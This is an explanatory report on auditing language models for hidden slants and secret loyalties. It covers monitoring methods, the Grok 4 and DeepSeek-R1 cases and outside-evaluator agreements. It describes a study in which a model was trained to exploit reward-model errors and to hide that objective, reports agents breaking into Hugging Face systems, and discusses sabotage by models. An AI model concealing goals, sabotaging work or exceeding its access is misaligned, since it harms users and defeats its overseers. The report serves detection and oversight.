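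Metaxa helped to build one such system, AI Watchman. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, then counts the refusals. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more pages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing pages about abortion medication, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send such medication by post. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusals returned to their previous level a week later.

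Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such coincidences cannot prove a cause. AI Watchman sorts its topics into 52 categories with an average of about 60 pages each, so one extra refusal raises a category's rate by nearly two percentage points. In most months, some political event will match at least one category. AI Watchman's procedure also changed on 15 August 2025. Since then, when an OpenAI model has refused a text because of its length, the system has sent a shortened version. This should reduce refusals, so it probably does not explain the rise in August, but it could make OpenAI's policy appear to have relaxed.

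A model's answers can change because the world has changed or because the model has. To distinguish these causes, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, asked some questions whose answers could reasonably change with campaign news and others whose answers should have stayed the same. If answers to the second group shift, the model or its software has probably changed. The researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They found gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, some of which matched announced updates while others had no known explanation.

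The supplier auditor could use invented firms in the same way. Suppose a chatbot with web search increasingly favours the real supplier A, while its answers about invented suppliers stay the same. Recent news about A could plausibly explain the shift, but a change aimed at A by name would produce the same pattern.

### Why daily testing produces false alarms

An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test on each day's new answers from an even-handed model has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, and should expect about 18 false alarms over a year.

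Pooling all the answers so far and testing the total every day doesn't solve the problem. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and ran a standard 5% test after every ten participants, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The result was significant at least once in about 35% of the simulations. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) explain that a false alarm is certain under unlimited checking, because the result drifts at random and eventually crosses the significance threshold.

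The betting test described for searches with many cells avoids this, because its 5% limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor looks. If the auditor bets 4% of the pot on each answer and the model names A 52% of the time, the imaginary dollar grows to the required $20 after about 3,700 answers on average, or 37 days at 100 answers a day.

A monitored model may be even-handed for months before it changes, and the pot shrinks in the meantime. After 100 days, the pot would typically hold about 0.03 cents. If the model then began to name A 52% of the time, the pot would take roughly another 137 days to reach $20. For a year of monitoring, the auditor does better to divide the dollar into twelve parts and start betting with a new part each month. The total still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 if the model stays even-handed. If the model changes at the start of a month,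 the auditor would detect it after about 70 days.

Intervals can have the same protection. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value, so the auditor can check it daily. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans' attitudes to asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and confidence sequences did so for only 20. But confidence sequences let a researcher stop early, which saved more than a fifth of the sample on average when an effect was 25% larger than the researcher had planned for.

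*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a betting test for checking whether a model still behaves as it did when a regulator approved it. The test gives the approved and current versions the same prompts, scores each answer for some behaviour and bets that the scores will differ. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to place the bets. The auditor can set a tolerance so that a trivial change does not raise an alarm.

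Richter and colleagues tested the method on models whose safety training they had removed to varying degrees, using toxicity as the score. With 2,000 samples, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it reported a change in fewer than 5% of runs when nothing had changed. An auditor could instead score whether the answer recommends A, but detecting a two-point change would take more samples than detecting the changes in that experiment.

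If the score comes from an unreliable grader, people have to check some of the answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines betting with prediction-powered inference so people can label answers one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence about an update is strong enough.

### Detecting silent updates

An auditor can save money by running a full audit only when a cheap check shows that the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programmers reach particular models. They collected 1.7 million responses over more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and compared the averages from one 24-hour period with those from the next.

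The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. One of the other three was in Grok 4, and none were at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

Few endpoints provide these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses only the answers. It looks for prompts whose first answer token varies even at temperature zero because two tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the weights can break such a tie. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five such prompts each, collecting 50 reference answers to each prompt and then three new ones a day. They found eight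 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Even hourly checks would cost only about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

These methods can help date a slant because retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, including those that determine its answers to unrelated prompts. An auditor can therefore learn when an update happened without knowing whom it favours. If repeated audits show that a slant began in the same week as an update, that update is the most likely cause.

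New hardware or compressed weights can also set off an alarm, however, so an alarm is not evidence of a slant. Monitoring a company's API may also miss a new system prompt in its own chatbot. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees in two cases and a faulty update in the third.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users saw from Grok 4's displayed searches that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial political questions. xAI called this behaviour unintended. The company said the model had information about who made it, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said when a user asked for its opinion.

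The final answers alone would have revealed much less. An auditor might have found that they agreed with Musk more often than other models' answers did, but training on posts from X, an instruction in the system prompt or a live search could each have produced that result. Turning off the search tool and removing the system prompt would help separate these causes. The auditor could also test xAI's explanation directly by telling the model that a different company had made it. If the agreement disappeared, the model's knowledge of its maker would be the likely cause.

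Timing would provide further evidence. If Musk announced a new position on an issue and Grok's answers moved towards it within hours, without any sign of an update, a live search would explain the change much better than training.

The Grok 4 system prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce from xAI's public repository includes an instruction not to trust the web or X when a user asks about the model's own preferences. The instruction looks like a remedy for the same behaviour and fits xAI's explanation, but it doesn't confirm that explanation, because it would discourage such searches whatever had caused them. The episode counts as a secret loyalty only if someone put the behaviour there on purpose, and outsiders have only xAI's word on that.

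### Why DeepSeek-R1 might write insecure code

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain why DeepSeek-R1 might write less secure code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes. But CrowdStrike tested the published weights, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app or API, so the pattern, if it is real, must come from the model itself. R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong must also come from the model.

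CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to produce insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese regulations, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". During that training, the model may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. Including those names in a system prompt could then make it behave badly in general, including by writing worse code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

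CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but an auditor could. A general negative association should also lower the quality of other work for the same groups, such as translations or business plans. Deliberate sabotage of their computer systems should mainly affect code, and should leave flaws that an attacker could use. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet had secret values written into its code, which an attacker might exploit. But the program was not valid PHP, the intended language, so it would not run and would be of little use for sabotage. That fits the accidental explanation better, although one example is weak evidence.

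Published weights also let auditors compare stages of training. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is public too. If the base model completes code equally well for customers in Tibet and elsewhere, later training is the likely cause. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's test allows another check, because DeepSeek made it by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. If the original Llama model writes equally good code for all the groups, the slant probably came from R1's answers. Neither comparison would show what DeepSeek intended, which would take evidence from its training records or staff.

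## Who has the access to run such an audit?

Anyone with a modest budget can run a paired-prompt audit through a model's API, the interface programmers use, but only the provider can see how the finished product treats its users. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access to some internal systems. These evaluators are looking mainly for models that deceive people or evade control, and none of the published plans mentions slants or includes user traffic.

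### From the public app to the training data

| Access | Who has it | What an auditor can do with it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Anyone | Test the product that people use, including search and memory | Message limits, bot detection, terms of use |
| API | Anyone who pays | Send thousands of paired prompts with fixed settings | Price, request limits, missing parts of the app |
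| Output probabilities | Customers of the few APIs that provide them | Measure slight preferences with few prompts | Little use for free text |
| Weights | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer | Keep a version unchanged, compare training stages, study the model's internal activity | Hardware costs, security |
| User logs | The provider | Measure how often a slant reaches people, replay real prompts | Privacy law, the provider's own policies |
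| Training data | The developer; anyone, for a few fully open models | Trace a slant to its source | Volume, copyright, trade secrets |

Testing the app is the most realistic option, but also the slowest. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used no more than 150 questions in any three hours, or 1,200 a day, to respect the providers' limits and avoid setting off bot detection. At that pace, a paired audit for a two-point slant would take a little over three days, but a paired search of 1,000 combinations of beneficiary and subject would take about 12 years.

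Providers' terms of use commonly forbid automated data collection from the app, so an auditor who does it may lose their account. Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may also sue researchers, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who audit or monitor language models in the public interest, and they urge universities to be ready to defend their researchers.

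An API avoids most of these obstacles because it is built for automated use. It also lets the auditor choose the model and fix its settings. A single audit is cheap, but regular monitoring costs more. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result for that prompt. A team that sent 1,000 prompts to ten models every week, 20 times each, would make 10.4 million calls a year, which would cost about $52,000 at half a cent per call.

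Every API request carries the customer's key, so the provider can tell who is asking. A provider with something to hide could give a known auditor better answers. To check for this, an auditor can send some probes from ordinary accounts and compare the results.

Auditors can test a model with open weights without involving its provider. CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 however it chose because DeepSeek had published the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can test the same version years later. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are available only to their developers and the few outsiders they give access to. Even with the weights, an auditor would lack the search system, memory and filters that surround the model in the app.

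Some companies that build services on another company's model also have user logs. A bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, will usually hold the records of its customers' conversations. It could audit them for a slant without asking the model's developer, if privacy law allows it to reuse the records this way. But the bank would learn only about its own service, with its own system prompt and kinds of question.

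### An exercise with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that imitate human judgements and score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One of these supposed errors was rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

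They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five and new ones described in its prompts. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could examine the model itself and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the objective by finding the small set of documents about reward models. Some of their methods used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and others used prompts that pressured the model into revealing information. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the objective.

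The result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The teams also differed in size and experience. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have made the task unrealistically easy, because the documents stated the supposed errors outright. Auditors would find no such documents for a slant that came from slightly warmer wording in millions of web pages. On the other hand, the researchers had trained their model to conceal what the auditors were looking for, which made the API team's task harder than an audit of an accidental slant would be.

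A statistical audit through the API could have found some of the model's habits. An auditor who compared its recipes with another model's would probably have noticed the extra chocolate, but only if they had thought to count it. The shared explanation for the chocolate and dozens of other oddities was in the training data.

### Why an API audit may not describe the app

In the app, the provider adds its own system prompt and may add web search, memory and filters for harmful content. The model can also differ. Metaxa and Engler point out that software running directly on a phone is likely to use a smaller, less capable model than the same company's online service.

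Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect between March and May 2026. They sent the same questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and ran each question five times. The API's answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and slightly more consistent between runs. For ChatGPT, the app and the API differed about as much as GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 did when both ran through the API.

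The researchers had turned memory off and disabled web search where they could (they had to ask Gemini not to use it), so those features probably don't explain most of the gap. They also tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts circulated online and changing the sampling and reasoning settings. This altered some results but did not reliably close the gap. One possible reason is that the app and API were not running exactly the same model. Providers generally don't reveal which version produced an answer in the app.

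A gap in accuracy may affect both sides equally, so it is not necessarily a slant. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering was one of the benchmarks with a significant gap, but a difference in accuracy does not show which groups gained or lost. The study is a good reason to check whether an API result holds in the app, but it does not prove that the result fails to hold there.

The check is feasible for one pair of suppliers. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,900 pairs on each side, as it does when comparing two model versions. At Wang and colleagues' pace, the app's share would take six or seven days.

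Search makes a larger difference. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their shopping questions to the app and then to the API, typically a fifth of a second after capturing the app's answer. On average, only 12.0% of the websites shown by either the app or the API were shown by both for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference must be ordinary variation between any two answers. Still, an auditor using the API to test whether the ChatGPT app's choice of sources favours supplier A would be studying a largely different set of sources.

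The Decoder describes a similar finding about news. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues found that ChatGPT's web version and API used different sources, and OpenAI does not explain why. The outlets ChatGPT cited still had an average political leaning close to the national average, so an odd selection of sources does not have to produce a political slant.

Audits of refusals face the same problem. *Dual Standards* (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the web versions moderated 18% of their responses, a higher share than the APIs did. An API audit could therefore miss a filter that blocks one side's requests more often than the other's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the web version and the API over 56 long ChatGPT conversations and concludes that API testing alone is not enough to understand how a chatbot behaves with people.

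Personalisation is harder to reproduce, because an auditor has to give each test account a history. *AI Pandering* (2026), for example, uses language models to play users with different political views in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, then compares what each kind of user is told. Each extra type of user has to be tested separately, so the number of probes grows quickly.

Providers' own tests can leave out parts of the product too. OpenAI excluded web search from its political-bias evaluation because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. Whatever access an auditor has, models can sometimes detect a test and respond differently.

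### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access, after news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Both companies also agreed to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

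The proposed terms were stricter at first. A Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

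On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

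Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in this tier. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

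OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the individual agreements at length.

| Evaluator | Subject | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
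| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its own report, subject to redactions and with no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
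| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The agreements also limit how the evaluators work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says the pilot does not give it access comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of its findings.

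Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Critics consider OpenAI's terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

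Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers. This would be less of a problem for a slant audit, which mostly involves asking standard questions and counting the answers.

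None of these arrangements provides for such an audit. METR cannot use customer data to measure how often a slant reaches Claude's users, because it is not allowed access to that data. Its work at OpenAI concentrates on a single training run. Transluce will review tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted). It might notice that OpenAI has no adequate test for favouritism towards a company or country, but the published plan does not include looking for that gap.

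Apollo comes closest to looking for a secret loyalty. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether the models have tried to do so during OpenAI's internal use. Apollo might well find a loyalty that an outsider had planted. But if senior people at the company had ordered the loyalty, the model would not be working against its developer's intentions, and Apollo's investigation might not cover it.

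Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Fixing a slant would benefit users, but it could make the finding impossible to reproduce. An evaluator should therefore save the original answers and, if possible, arrange for the developer to keep the old version of the model.

### What governments can require

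The United States has approached political slant through government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

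The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04, published in December 2025. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. They can also ask for details such as system prompts and bias test results. Under the order, agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

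These rules mainly require vendors to submit documents. They set no maximum slant or minimum sample size, and they don't require an independent audit. A vendor could submit a high score from its own even-handedness test without revealing which side its model favoured in the remaining cases. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because a model's answers alone can't show what its developer intended. An agency could still learn a good deal by testing the product itself before signing the contract, and this would cost very little compared with the purchase.

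Metaxa and Engler call the order misguided and harmful, and say other policymaking on the subject is in its infancy. They cite a review by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, which found that US states had proposed laws on election misinformation from chatbots but had not enacted any.

European law gives researchers a stronger position on paper. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation requires its provider to assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so as of early December most of these duties have not yet taken effect.

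Once they do, researchers at universities and similar organisations will be able to apply through a national regulator for data on subjects such as risks to elections or consumers. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The provider can object that a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security, but must then propose another way to supply what the researchers need.

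It is uncertain how useful this will be for a slant audit. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI might argue that conversations without a web search fall outside the rules. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, only OpenAI's and Google's AI assistants have such a designation, so the rules give researchers no right to Claude's logs, for example. Europe's separate AI Act applies more widely. Metaxa and Engler note that its code of practice requires developers of large models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. That duty does not require them to open their records to researchers.

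The most far-reaching American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would not need a company's invitation, but a government can also benefit from a slant. If the evaluators audited political content, they would need to publish their methods and prompts so others could check for partisanship.

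### Should outsiders have more access?

The main argument for wider access is that a provider has a conflict of interest when it audits its own product. It may have introduced the slant or profit from it, and it decides which results to publish. Metaxa and Engler add that social media companies have shared data only intermittently and half-heartedly, and that AI companies face similar incentives because researchers may use the data to criticise them. They think the companies would also benefit from sharing data, since good evidence leads to more accurate public debate and better products.

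Privacy is a serious objection to sharing user logs, but a much weaker one if the provider replays the prompts itself and releases only the totals. An embedded evaluator could make those totals easier to trust by inspecting the provider's software and running it on artificial conversations with a known slant. Anthropic, for example, could let METR do this without giving it any customer data.

Security concerns apply mostly to a model's weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. They are a much weaker reason to keep audit results secret. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers can repair, from behavioural flaws, which include most of the problems Transluce studies. Transluce warns developers about vulnerabilities in advance, much as cybersecurity researchers do. Telling the public that a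 model names supplier A 52% of the time gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit. But if an auditor discovered a password that activated a secret loyalty, a delay would be justified, since anyone who knew the password might be able to use it.

Companies also fear that evaluators could take confidential information to competitors, according to The Indian Express. The measures under discussion included having staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One person familiar with past dealings said that the information companies want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

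Redactions don't always hide something important, and an evaluator who has seen the full text can tell readers whether they do. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. It concluded that publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. This is only one report from one company.

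The commercial objection to a slant audit is stronger at some levels of access than at others. How often a model recommends each supplier reveals very little about how the developer built it, but the training documents that would show where a slant came from may be among the company's most valuable secrets. An embedded evaluator could read them and publish only a conclusion, but readers would have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

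That trust is harder to earn while companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company can't veto the report. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, and promises to list rejected requests, which makes another visible. A legal right of access would go further because researchers would no longer need the company's goodwill, but applying through a regulator may be too slow to catch a slant that lasts a week.

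More simply, providers could offer research accounts for their apps, with higher message limits, permission to automate, and control over search and memory. These would let auditors test the product people actually use. Competitors might try to use them to copy a model's behaviour, but providers could vet applicants and cap the volume. The accounts would expose no user data, weights or training documents, because auditors would see only the kind of answers the app already gives anyone.
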